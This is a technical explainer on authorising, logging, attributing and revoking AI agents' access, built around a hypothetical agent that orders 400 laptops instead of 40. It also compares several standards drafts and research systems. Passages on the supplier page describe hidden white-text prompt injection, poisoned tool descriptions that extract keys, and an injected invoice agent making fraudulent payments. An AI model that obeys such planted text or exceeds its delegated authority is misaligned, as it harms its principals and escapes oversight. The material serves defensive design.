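Kasselman and colleagues disagree most clearly with Ibrahim and Li about the warehouse agent. Kasselman and colleagues let it authenticate with its own credential and receive a token without a user. Ibrahim and Li require every agent to work under a user's delegation, so someone, perhaps the warehouse manager, would have to delegate authority to it. An investigator would then have a person to ask, but the manager's name could become a formality on thousands of orders the manager never saw.

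For a shared agent, the simplest solution is for "sub" to identify the person who made each request. A team account would be easier to set up but would hide which member made the request. Kasselman and colleagues provide for users, other systems and agents acting for themselves, but do not discuss teams. The relationship graph that Ibrahim and Li use can represent groups, so it could allow any member of the purchasing team to instruct P while identifying the member who did.

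### Human approval and consent fatigue

Alice's employer could also ask her to approve the final order. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, from an approval, which confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Alice's original request to P would lead to a grant. If P later asked Alice for permission to spend $70,000, her yes would be an approval.

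A click in P's own window is weak evidence of approval, because P could display "40 laptops" and send 400, and S could not tell what Alice saw. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient authorization. The authorization server has to issue a grant, for example after sending a notification to an app on Alice's phone. They suggest an existing OpenID protocol for this, but warn that it fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation mid-task and that more design work may be needed.

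Requiring more approvals doesn't necessarily give a person more control. If Q asks Alice for access to each of 20 suppliers' websites, the order for 400 laptops is the twenty-first request, and she may click "allow" without reading it. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on login systems, in which a thief with a stolen password sends one login prompt after another until the owner accepts. An agent's requests can wear a user down in the same way even when there is no attacker.

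NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible remedy. Alice would approve a plan once, such as "compare up to 20 suppliers, then order at most 40 laptops for at most $60,000", and P and Q would ask again only if they needed to depart from it. NIST says AI model providers are still working on such solutions and that standards may not exist yet. A plan needs enforceable limits, because if Alice approved only "compare prices and place the order", the plan would allow the order for 400 laptops.

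Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that reduce or improve requests for approval:

- MiniScope selects the permissions that cover a proposed plan.
- Prudentia takes access policies into account while the agent is planning, so that it chooses steps that need fewer approvals.
- Janus applies the user's standing rules first. It passes the remaining cases to an assistant, which can consult the user.
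- SUDP ties each approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved.

SUDP would deal most directly with the laptop order. If Alice approved 40 laptops from S for $60,000, the program holding the credentials would refuse to order 400. SUDP would also protect her if P's window showed the wrong number, provided she read the standard description instead. But consent fatigue would return if every price check needed its own approval.

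Janus could miss an unusual order that fits an old rule. If Alice had once allowed all purchases from S, the rule would cover this order too, and Janus could let it through without asking her. Standing rules are better suited to the price checks, which are frequent and easy to undo. For the order itself, the employer could combine a fixed spending limit with an approval tied to the exact quantity and price. Alice would then get one request, for the order, instead of 21. That approval should also expire quickly, because Zhou and Zhang warn that a delayed operation can run after its approval is no longer valid. For example, Alice might cancel the purchase before Q sends the order.

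## How an action is recorded and attributed

Tokens expire within minutes or hours, but a company might not investigate the order for 400 laptops until the boxes arrive. By then, the only evidence is what the systems recorded at the time. An investigator has to establish three links: from the order to Q, which placed it; from Q back through P to Alice, whose authority the agents used; and from the order to whatever Q had read before it asked for 400. The company may have evidence for only some of these links. For example, its log may name both Q and Alice but omit the product page that Q read a few seconds before placing the order.

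In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues put these links under separate headings: logging, access delegation and data-flow tracking. They would track data flows to judge the risk of an action before the agent takes it. A system built only for that purpose could discard the data-flow history after deciding, leaving the investigator without the last link. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to ensure non-repudiation for those actions and tie them to a person's authorisation.

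### What each framework asks for

Several frameworks use the word "attribution" or a similar term, usually without defining it. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a non-binding comment, comes closest to a definition. It recommends logging every action with the agent's identity, the person or organisation that authorised the agent, the specific grant that permitted the action, and the context in which it occurred, which could include a product page. It also calls for records that run from the prompt through the chain of calls to the action, so that auditors can work out why something happened as well as what and when.

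Kasselman and colleagues say in the March version of their IETF draft that auditors should be able to trace each action to whoever took it and to the authority behind it, and to find out why anyone's access later changed. They require a record of the agent and of any user or system it acts for, but only recommend that operators be able to rebuild the whole chain. Their list of minimum fields does not include what the agent read, so a company could log Q and Alice, leave out P and the product page, and still have every required field. The working-group draft that replaced this one may set different fields.

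The Coalition for Secure AI prefers the term "accountability", and says that without it, no one can tell what an agent did and with whose authority. Its core principles require that delegation chains remain visible in logs and that an organisation can reconstruct which agents existed, what each was allowed to do and what it did. The appendix that explains how to do this only recommends the reconstruction. The coalition wants enough information to show how actions started and spread, but its list of log fields has no entry for an agent's inputs.

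In its August post, NIST links accountability to verifying the identity and permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. This verification covers Q and its authority but not the page. A reader commented that a system that checks identity only at the start will miss "the object it read on the third hop".

According to Kotz, two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, asked NIST for a clear distinction between human intent and agent execution. In the laptop case, the company would have to record the 40 laptops Alice wanted separately from the 400 Q ordered, because a log of only the final order wouldn't show that the two numbers differed.

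When an agent logs in with a person's credentials, the logs show that person instead of the agent. Members of the OpenID Foundation group report that private equity firms run assistants that log in as partners of the firm to review merger documents, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. Even when an agent has its own credential, it can be unclear which person to record for an action. For example, an agent that serves a twelve-member chat channel may act on one member's message using permissions that only another member has. OAuth is designed for one person granting access, so the company has to decide whose name to record.

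### The laptop order in seven log entries

Suppose the employer and S kept the following records, all labelled with the same task number. The values are invented.

```
1 14:02:05 login server  GRANT    Alice to P: max 40, max $60,000; grant g51
2 14:02:11 P             SEND     to Q: "40 laptops, at most $60,000"
3 14:02:12 login server  TOKEN    t88 from g51; Alice, via P, to Q; orders.create
4 14:03:02 Q             READ     supplier page; hash 9c1e; copy saved
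5 14:03:09 Q             REQUEST  400 laptops, $600,000; "minimum order is 400"
6 14:03:10 gateway       ALLOW    token t88; orders.create; policy v12
7 14:03:11 S             ACCEPT   400 laptops; agent Q, user Alice; token t88
```

Alice approved 40, and P passed on 40. The number 400 first appears in entry 5, after Q read the supplier's page. Entry 7 matches entry 5, so S stored what Q sent. If the entries are accurate, only two of the six explanations given at the start remain: Q made the mistake unaided, or the page led it to ask for 400. The entries also show why nothing stopped the order. The token in entry 3 lacked the limit set in entry 1's grant, and the gateway (the checkpoint between the employer's agents and outside services) correctly applied a rule that allowed any order.

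Some of the seven entries are better evidence than others. P wrote entry 2 about itself, and Q wrote entries 4 and 5. An attacker who controlled Q could have logged a harmless page and an invented reason. The login server, the gateway and S wrote their entries independently of Q, so those entries are better evidence of what reached them. For the same reason, the program around the model should write Q's entries, rather than the model itself, and a separate gateway should fetch and save web pages if the company can arrange it.

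The entries are also split between two companies. S has only entry 7 and would have to ask Alice's employer for the rest, and the employer can't search S's log. The shared task number can link the two companies' entries only if S accepts it with the order and stores it.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests rebuilding a chain by retrieving all events with the same correlation identifier, here the task number, and sorting them by delegation depth. Depth isn't in the coalition's main list of fields, so it would have to come from a "delegation path", which the coalition lists as an extension field. Without that field, an investigator would have to sort by time, which could put entries 5 to 7 in the wrong order because they are a second apart on three machines whose clocks may disagree by more than that.

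### What a missing field hides

The frameworks ask for overlapping sets of fields. In the table, "required" and "recommended" reflect each text's own wording.

| Field | Who asks for it | What an investigator can't recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Kasselman and colleagues require it; Coalition for Secure AI and OpenID Foundation recommend it | Whether Q, another agent or Alice placed the order |
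| User or system the agent acted for | Kasselman and colleagues require it where there is one; the other two recommend it | Whose authority Q used |
| Earlier agents in the chain | Coalition for Secure AI requires the chain to stay visible; the other two recommend being able to rebuild it | That P took part, and so whether P changed the number |
| Grant and its limits | Coalition for Secure AI and OpenID Foundation recommend it | That 400 was more than Alice had allowed |
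| Resource and action | Kasselman and colleagues require it; Coalition for Secure AI recommends it | What Q did with its access |
| Decision and policy version | Kasselman and colleagues require the decision; Coalition for Secure AI recommends both | Whether the gateway broke a good rule or followed a bad one |
| Correlation identifier | Kasselman and colleagues require it; Coalition for Secure AI recommends it | Which entries on different systems belong to one task |
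| Attestation state | Kasselman and colleagues require it if it influenced the decision; Coalition for Secure AI recommends it | Whether Q was running approved software |
| Inputs, with a saved copy | OpenID Foundation recommends logging context, without specifying a copy | Whether the page could have caused the order |

A field can be present but too vague. "Action: create order" would satisfy most of these lists, but the investigator also needs the quantity and the price. A hash of the page can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from a hash such as "9c1e", so the hash is not enough by itself.

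The minimum list from Kasselman and colleagues covers what the agent requested and whether the system authorised it, not whether the supplier carried it out. That matters when a reply goes missing. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not know whether a message arrived if the acknowledgement fails, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If S accepted the order but its reply never reached Q, Q might send the order again. A unique number for each order would let S recognise the repeat. Without it, the log could show two requests but not whether S owed the company 400 laptops or 800.

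Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself. An investigator then needs the login server's records to learn what token t88 permitted.

Those records matter more as credentials become shorter-lived. The OpenID Foundation reports finding tokens in production that last four months, and recommends lifetimes of minutes instead. But an expired token that left no record makes an incident harder to investigate than an old password would. The foundation therefore recommends logging every token issuance, exchange, narrowing and expiry, including the token's issuer, its recipient, the person behind it, its scope, audience and validity period, and the service's final decision.

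### Tamper-evident logs

An employee who wanted to blame S could change entry 5 from 400 to 40, making S appear to have inflated the order. Booth and colleagues ask about "tamper-proof" logs, which would prevent this change. Kasselman and colleagues require "tamper-evident" logs, which let someone detect it afterwards, a more realistic aim when the company's own administrators control the storage. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for logs that are both "immutable" and tamper-evident, but none of the three sources specifies a method.

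A common one is the hash chain. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th log entry, H a cryptographic hash function and *h*₀ an agreed starting value. The system stores a hash with each entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means the program joins the previous hash to the new entry before hashing them. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. If the employee changes entry 5, its stored hash *h*₅ no longer matches. Correcting *h*₅ makes *h*₆ wrong, and correcting *h*₆ makes *h*₇ wrong.

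An employee who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all three hashes. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If the auditor received *h*₇ at 14:05, recomputing the chain after any later change to entries 1 to 7 gives an *h*₇ that doesn't match the auditor's copy. Entries written since the auditor last received a hash are unprotected, and an employee could delete them without breaking the chain, because a shorter chain is still valid.

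Checking a single entry in a plain chain requires recomputing every hash between that entry and a deposited one. Large logs often arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree instead, so that the proof for one entry among *n* needs only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

A matching chain shows that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries covered by the deposited hash since the deposit. It doesn't show that those entries were true or that the system recorded everything. The OpenID Foundation group found one way that events can go unrecorded. When a connection switches from ordinary web requests to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic, monitoring tools that inspect web requests can no longer see the messages. A log built from those tools would have a gap in the middle of the task, but its hash chain would still match.

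### Signed receipts

A hash chain protects one company's log, and the other company still has to take that log on trust. Signed receipts give each side something it can show the other. When S accepts the order, it creates a short record *r* containing a hash of the request, the token identifier, its decision and the time. It signs *r* with its private key *k* and returns the signature to the employer:

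*s* = Sign(*k*, *r*)

Anyone with S's public key can check *s*. The employer can then show that S's key signed an acceptance of this exact request, and S can't easily claim that it received an order for 40. S can also keep the order that Q signed as evidence of the quantity, as long as the signature covers it. The time in the receipt is only S's claim unless an independent timestamping service signs it too.

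Linking the order to Alice requires separate evidence. The login server's signature on t88 shows that the employer's server stated that Alice had authorised Q, which may be enough for S to hold the employer to the order. To show that Alice herself authorised Q, a device that only she controls would have to sign an approval containing the text "40 laptops, at most $60,000". The OAuth Actor Receipts draft would add similar evidence for P's part in the chain.

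Old signatures are also harder to check than new ones. If Q's certificate lasted an hour, a court looking at the order a year later needs the certificate, the issuer's public key from that time, and some evidence that the order was signed within that hour. A company that saves the signed order but deletes the certificate may be unable to use the order as evidence.

### Recorded intent

Entry 5 includes a reason, "minimum order is 400". Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and the Coalition for Secure AI proposes putting that intent in a token as a claim, for example "process_invoice" with a risk level of "high". Depending on the declared purpose, a policy could then allow an agent to read data but not change it.

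"Intent" can refer here to Alice's instruction, the declared purpose of the task or the model's explanation for a particular step. Alice's instruction is the most useful for attribution, because the investigator can compare the order with it. A declared purpose of "buy laptops" fits an order for 40 or 400 equally well. The explanation is the least reliable, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that omits the text that changed its output, and an attacker who can plant "order 400" on a page can also plant a reason for it.

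Signing the explanation doesn't help with this. Q's signature on entry 5 would show that somebody used Q's key to sign the words "minimum order is 400", but S may have no minimum order. An investigator should treat the reason as a lead and check the page, where the same phrase may appear.

### When a supplier's page caused the order

Suppose the saved page contains a line of white text on a white background telling purchasing agents that the minimum order is 400 and that they should adjust the quantity without asking. Every technical record is in order. Q's software was the approved version, its credential was valid, and its signature covers the quantity, so the order is correctly attributed to Q.

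The employer can also attribute the order to the page, but not from the log alone. The log shows that Q read the page seven seconds before it asked for 400, but the order might have been Q's own mistake. The employer can test this by running the same version of Q many times, half with the saved page and half with a copy without the hidden line. If Q ordered 400 in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line very probably caused the order. One run each way would show little, because a model's output can vary between runs. The test needs the same model version, instructions, tools and everything else Q had read, and may become impossible once the model's supplier retires that version.

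The investigator also needs the page as Q received it. Visiting the address again may not help, because the owner may have changed the page, and a website can send agents different text from what it sends people. The investigator needs the tool descriptions Q received for similar reasons. The OpenID Foundation describes tools that seem harmless at first, such as one that supplies a random fact each day, and later change their behaviour to steal data. Researchers at Invariant Labs showed that attacks through such tools could extract login keys and configuration files from Claude Desktop and Cursor, two widely used AI applications. If Q had read a poisoned tool description instead of a poisoned page, a log of web pages would show nothing unusual. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ETDI, in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition, so a log could record exactly which version an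 agent used.

Zhou and Zhang also argue that a retrieved document can supply facts that influence a decision, but doesn't gain authority by entering the agent's context. The supplier's page was a proper source for the price, but it had no authority to change the quantity, which was Alice's to set. A log that recorded the origin of each value in the order might read "price: supplier page; quantity: supplier page", and the second entry would reveal the problem. Some research systems check where values came from before the agent acts. ToolFence, for example, uses rules that specify which sources may supply sensitive values in a tool call, so it could reject a quantity that came from a web page.

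It's hard to assign those origins when a language model composes the order. The model reads Alice's instruction and the page together, and the text it produces doesn't mark which source a number came from. A cautious system could treat everything Q produces after reading an outside page as tainted. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a similar policy, which can bar agents that have handled sensitive data from outside services until someone clears them. For a purchasing agent, the tainting rule would flag nearly every order, because Q can't compare prices without reading suppliers' pages. Copying the quantity from Alice's grant into the order without passing it through the model would avoid the problem for that value.

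Even a convincing test does not establish who planted the line. S may have written it to sell more laptops. It could also have come from a reseller who supplied the product description, a customer who left a review, or an intruder who broke into the website. The employer's records trace the line only as far as the page's address. S's records of who edited the page might identify the source, but S may be reluctant to hand them over.

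The cause of an action doesn't determine who pays for it either. According to Kotz, the two coalitions want companies to be able to assign responsibility when an agent's identity is compromised, when someone misconfigures the system, or when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. The laptop order doesn't clearly fit any of these cases. Nobody compromised Q's identity. The team that issued tokens without a spending limit arguably misconfigured them. Q exceeded the authority Alice gave P, but not the authority in the token that S saw. S could argue that it accepted a valid order, and the employer could reply that S's own page caused the order. The companies would have to settle the dispute under their contract or in court, and a good log would give both sides facts to argue from.

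Attribution becomes much harder if agents share an account. In one of the coalition's failure scenarios, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an invoice agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments under a shared technical account. The investigator then has to find out which program acted before asking what it had read. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a purchasing agent with a reused account breaks spending rules and changes suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which explains the orders on its own.

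### Auditing delegations

Auditors in Bradshaw's example notice the problem two weeks after launch. They could have found part of it earlier, because the agent had no named sponsor and its account had broad permissions from the first day. Unlike an investigation, which traces a harmful action back to the authority behind it, a periodic review starts with the authority and examines what it would allow.

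Alice's employer could sample grants each month and compare each one with the tokens that the login server issued from it. The comparison would show that the tokens for S had no limits, although the users' grants did. This gap would exist even if every order that month had been correct. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue that evaluators testing an agent should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what the agent has done, because completing a task successfully doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

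The Coalition for Secure AI lists questions that an auditor should be able to answer from logs on demand, including which agents were active in a given period, what permissions each had, and which policies and delegations justified each action. It gives simple searches for some of them. For instance, to find the agents active between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, an auditor selects those created before *t*₂ and either retired after *t*₁ or not yet retired. This search finds only registered agents, so it would miss an unregistered agent working under an employee's own account. The auditor should therefore also look for accounts that behave like software, such as one that places orders all night.

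Kasselman and colleagues recommend that compliance checks compare recorded behaviour with the company's own policy, which should have version numbers so that auditors can tell which rules applied at the time. They leave the criteria to each company, so a company could pass its own audit with a policy that permits orders of any size. A useful review has to assess both the policy and whether the agents followed it.

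Someone outside the team that runs the agents should do the review and draw at least part of the sample at random. If the purchasing systems team chose which of P's grants to examine, it would probably choose ones it already understood.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and by the deployer, which uses it.

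Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular may affect how long a company can keep prompts and names.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Companies can check the current dates in the latest consolidated text of the Act.

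Buying laptops isn't on the Annex III list, so the logging duties probably wouldn't apply to P and Q, though they probably would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. The Act specifies minimum log fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention an agent identifier, a delegation chain, saved web pages or protection against tampering.

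Because the duty covers only logs "under their control", an employer whose recruitment agent passed part of its work to another company's agent would have to keep its own logs but not the other company's. Article 12 doesn't require the two sets of logs to share a task number. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If a rejected applicant brought a claim in the eighth month, the employer could already have lawfully deleted the records of what the agent had read.

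## How access is withdrawn

Suppose that, while Q is still comparing prices, Alice learns that another department has 40 unused laptops. She clicks "cancel" in P's window. P stops, but Q may still have a valid token and a half-finished order at S, and neither Q nor S has received notice. To prevent the purchase, the company has to withdraw the right authority and notify every system that could still act on it.

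### Five things a company can withdraw

| What the company withdraws | Usual method | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A token | Expiry, OAuth revocation or a status check | Other tokens from the same grant |
| Q's credential | Ending renewal, revoking the certificate or destroying the key | Bearer tokens that Q obtained earlier |
| One delegation, such as Alice's to P | A change in the authorization server's records | Q's authority from other users |
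| Q's registration | Suspending or retiring the registry entry and Q's accounts | Access at services that never get the update |
| Work under way | Cancelling the task and blocking its effects at the service | Orders that S has already accepted |

If the company revoked Q's certificate because Alice changed her mind, Q would stop working for every employee who uses it. If a thief copied Q's private key and the company withdrew only Alice's delegation, the thief could still use the authority of everyone else who works with Q.

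*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent's registration: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension lets the company stop Q during an investigation and bring it back afterwards. A retired agent keeps its registry entry so that old log entries still refer to an identifiable agent, and the entry should also keep the names of past owners. According to the paper, revocation is harder for agents than for departing employees. An employee leaves on a known date, but a company may need to withdraw an agent's access because a task ended, a tool disappeared, someone changed the prompt, or planted text got into the agent's memory.

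### How the withdrawal reaches a service

A token or certificate contains an expiry time, which the service compares with its own clock, so access ends without a message. Expiry works even when the network between two companies is down, but it can't end access early.

A program can withdraw access through OAuth token revocation. It sends the token to the authorization server, which marks the token as invalid. A service that verifies only a token's signature and expiry time never contacts the server, so it goes on accepting a revoked token until the token expires. The service can instead ask the server whether each token is still active, a check called introspection. Kasselman and colleagues allow both ways of checking tokens in the July version of their IETF draft. Introspection adds a network request to every call, so a service may store the reply for a while, and during that time it can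 accept a revoked token.

With shared signals, the server contacts S. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) lets one organisation send signed security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines types of event, such as the end of a user's session. S could discard Q's token as soon as it received such an event. However, S might respond to a session event by ending everything Alice has open there, when only Q's delegation needed to be withdrawn.

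SCIM manages accounts. If S keeps an account for Q, the employer's identity system can use SCIM to deactivate or delete it. This suits retiring Q better than cancelling a purchase, because the account may serve many users. S also has to check the account's status when a token arrives, because if it checks only at login, an old token may still work after the account is deactivated or deleted.

An issuer can withdraw a short-lived certificate by not renewing it and letting it expire. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a faster design for keys in secure hardware. The component that holds the keys subscribes to shared signals and destroys an agent's keys when the company's identity provider revokes that agent's access. The design also uses DPoP to tie access tokens to the agent's key, so an agent that has lost its key can't use a token even if the token hasn't expired. Other events can trigger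 revocation, including a failed attestation, a break in the chain of action records, or a signature counter that hasn't increased, which suggests that someone has cloned the credential.

### Three ten-minute tokens

Short lifetimes limit the delay only if agents can't extend their access by exchanging tokens. Suppose Q passes the ordering to a third agent, R, and every token lasts ten minutes. P receives a token for Q at 14:00:00, and Alice withdraws her approval one second later. If the authorization server checks only the token an agent presents, and gives each new token a full ten minutes, the agents can keep exchanging tokens just before they expire.

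| Token | Issued | Expiry with a fresh ten minutes | Expiry if no token may outlive its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's token for Q | 14:00:00 | 14:10:00 | 14:10:00 |
| Q's token for R | 14:09:59 | 14:19:59 | 14:10:00 |
| R's token for S | 14:19:58 | 14:29:58 | Not issued, because Q's token has expired |

R can still place an order at 14:29:57, nearly 30 minutes after Alice withdrew access. At two calls a second, an agent could make about 3,600 calls in that time.

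In general, let *L* be the lifetime, *t*ᵢ the time at which the server issues token *i*, and *e*ᵢ its expiry. With fresh lifetimes,

*e*ᵢ₊₁ = *t*ᵢ₊₁ + *L*, where *t*ᵢ₊₁ < *e*ᵢ

so the last of *n* tokens can expire almost *nL* after the server issued the first. If no token may outlive its parent, the rule becomes

*e*ᵢ₊₁ = min(*t*ᵢ₊₁ + *L*, *e*ᵢ)

and every token in the chain expires by *t*₁ + *L*. The limit is then ten minutes, however many agents take part.

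*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes that each credential passed to a child agent have a narrower scope than its parent credential and expire no later. Each credential would also contain a hash of the person's original instruction. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from March that was due to expire on 27 September 2026.

The server could also check at every exchange whether Alice's grant is still valid. Q's request at 14:09:59 would then fail, and any token issued before the withdrawal would last at most ten minutes more. But this check requires access to the record of her grant, which an authorization server at another company may not have. The token includes an expiry time, so the other server can apply the cap without checking that record.

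Because of the ten-minute cap, a long task such as a 25-minute price comparison requires P to go back to the authorization server at least twice and start a new chain each time. P can do this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. If Alice's withdrawal didn't also cancel the refresh token, P could keep starting new chains indefinitely despite the cap.

### What the frameworks require

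Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". Under their draft, a company could rely on expiry alone. Subscribing to shared signals is optional, but a service that receives a revocation notice must enforce it "without undue delay" and stop using cached decisions that are no longer valid. The draft doesn't define undue delay. A one-minute delay might be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but not for one that pays invoices.

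The draft requires logs to record each revocation and its cause. It has no specific rule for Q's token when Alice withdraws P's authority.

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper covers sub-agents directly, but its wording is stronger for retiring an agent than for revoking a delegation. When someone revokes a delegation, all delegations further down the chain "SHOULD" become invalid, either through a central revocation service or through events sent to the systems involved. When a company retires an agent, it "MUST" revoke the agent's identity, invalidate its tokens, securely erase its private keys and revoke any rights the agent has passed on. A company could therefore meet the paper's mandatory requirements and still leave Q active after Alice cancels, as long as it took these steps when it retired P.

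The coalition recommends delegation tokens that last seconds to minutes and a revocation service that works in "near real-time", but sets no deadline. It also offers milder measures than full revocation. After unusual payments, for example, a security team could narrow the agent's permissions or turn off automatic payments and require a person to approve each one. For highly capable agents, any gateway that enforces access must refuse requests if it fails, and the company must define a safe fallback, such as halting the agent.

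Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate, bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article sets no time limit in seconds and doesn't mention sub-agents or tokens. Someone could safely halt a recruitment agent while another company's agent continued with work it had already received.

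| | Status | Active withdrawal | Time limit | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues, July 2026 | Internet-Draft, since replaced | Optional, but services must act on notices they receive | "Without undue delay" | No specific rule |
| Coalition for Secure AI, March 2026 | Industry paper | Required at retirement, recommended for single delegations | "Near real-time", with no figure | Required at retirement, recommended for single delegations |
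| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, for high-risk systems | A way to interrupt the system, as appropriate | None | Not mentioned |

NIST's concept paper only asks questions on the subject, so it sets no rule to compare with these.

### Removing one link

Cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one delegation also withdraws everything that depends on it, is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the design team has its own agent, M, which also uses Q. Q then receives authority through both P and M. If Alice's company withdraws the link from P to Q and cuts off everything below it, the design team loses Q too.

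Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access in such cases. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph *G*. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that a trusted starting point, such as a user, can reach by following valid arrows. If the company removes arrow *e*, the agents that should lose access are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

These are the agents that the removal makes unreachable. Q stays active because the path through M remains. If R, the ordering agent, gets its authority only from Q, it stays active too.

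When several links are withdrawn at once, assessing each withdrawal separately and combining the results can miss agents that should lose access. Removing either P's link or M's link alone cuts off nobody, but removing both leaves Q without any valid authority. Combining the two separate results therefore fails to cut off Q. In nearly 40,000 simulated batches of two to four links, this method missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

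VERA also covers delegation chains that cross organisations. Deleting a permission in the employer's system doesn't affect an agent that another company runs, even if that agent's authority came only through the deleted link. Each organisation therefore signs the delegations it makes, the ones its agents accept and the ones it withdraws. A service can use these records to check an agent's authority without asking a central server.

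Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of these combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority. They also replayed 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent had another valid source. VERA kept the agent active every time, while a simple cascade always cut it off. In 880 other comparisons, the correct result included agents at another organisation, and a cascade limited to one organisation always missed some of them.

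These totals follow largely from the definitions and the chosen workflows, so they don't show how often companies would run into the problem. The researchers' survey of 28 third-party applications is better evidence. They extracted 18 graphs that suited the test, and eight contained an agent with several sources of authority. Sharing seems common enough that a revocation system should handle it, though 18 graphs are a small sample.

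VERA's assumptions restrict its use more than its computing time does. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype worked out who should lose access in about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took about half a second. However, VERA treats any one valid path as enough, so a company that requires approval from both purchasing and finance would need a different formula. It also assumes that organisations don't sign contradictory records, and it relies on other systems to deliver revocation notices.

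### Access that ends without a message

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) removes the need to deliver a revocation notice. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and a child agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the heartbeat using its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If the operator of parent P shuts it down, the heartbeats stop, and child Q soon has no recent heartbeat to present.

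Let *W* be the maximum accepted age of a heartbeat, Δ the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Access then ends within

*W* + Δ + *ε*

of the shutdown. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of ten seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

The design depends on some conditions:

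- The parent's signing key must be in secure hardware. A thief who copied it could produce valid heartbeats after the shutdown, and the company would have to tell every service to reject the key.
- The service must have received the parent's public key before it lost contact with the company.
- Clocks have to agree closely. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70 seconds.
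- Someone else has to notice that P is misbehaving and shut it down.

An agent in the middle of a chain also has to stop signing when its parent stops, because the published verification steps check only the immediate parent's heartbeat.

In a test with 49 agents on four levels, Deochake shut down the top agent, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the test's 20-second limit. In another test, five agents using GPT-4o-mini kept working after their parent stopped. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds before services rejected all further calls. Deochake also instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on, but all ten of its attempts failed because the check took place outside the model.

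Deochake reports that the window is 90 times shorter than with OAuth, assuming OAuth tokens that last an hour. Compared with ten-minute tokens in a chain with a proper expiry cap, it is 15 times shorter, which is still a large difference for an agent that can place an order in seconds.

The drawback is that a network fault has the same effect as a shutdown. If P's heartbeats don't reach Q, Q stops working even though Alice still wants the laptops. In a simulation that lost one heartbeat in ten, services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts, so occasional losses do little harm, but a long outage would stop every agent below P.

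### When a notice arrives and nothing happens

Companies that send revocation notices need to know when the revocation is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, point out that OAuth's revocation standard already allows for the fact that an invalidation may reach some servers later than others. A separate proposal, Global Token Revocation, distinguishes accepting a revocation request from completing it, but it defines completion for the issuer, not for the gateways that control agents' access to their tools.

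The researchers separate six stages, which they number C0 to C5:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sender puts a signed notice in its queue.
- C2: the receiver acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiver stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

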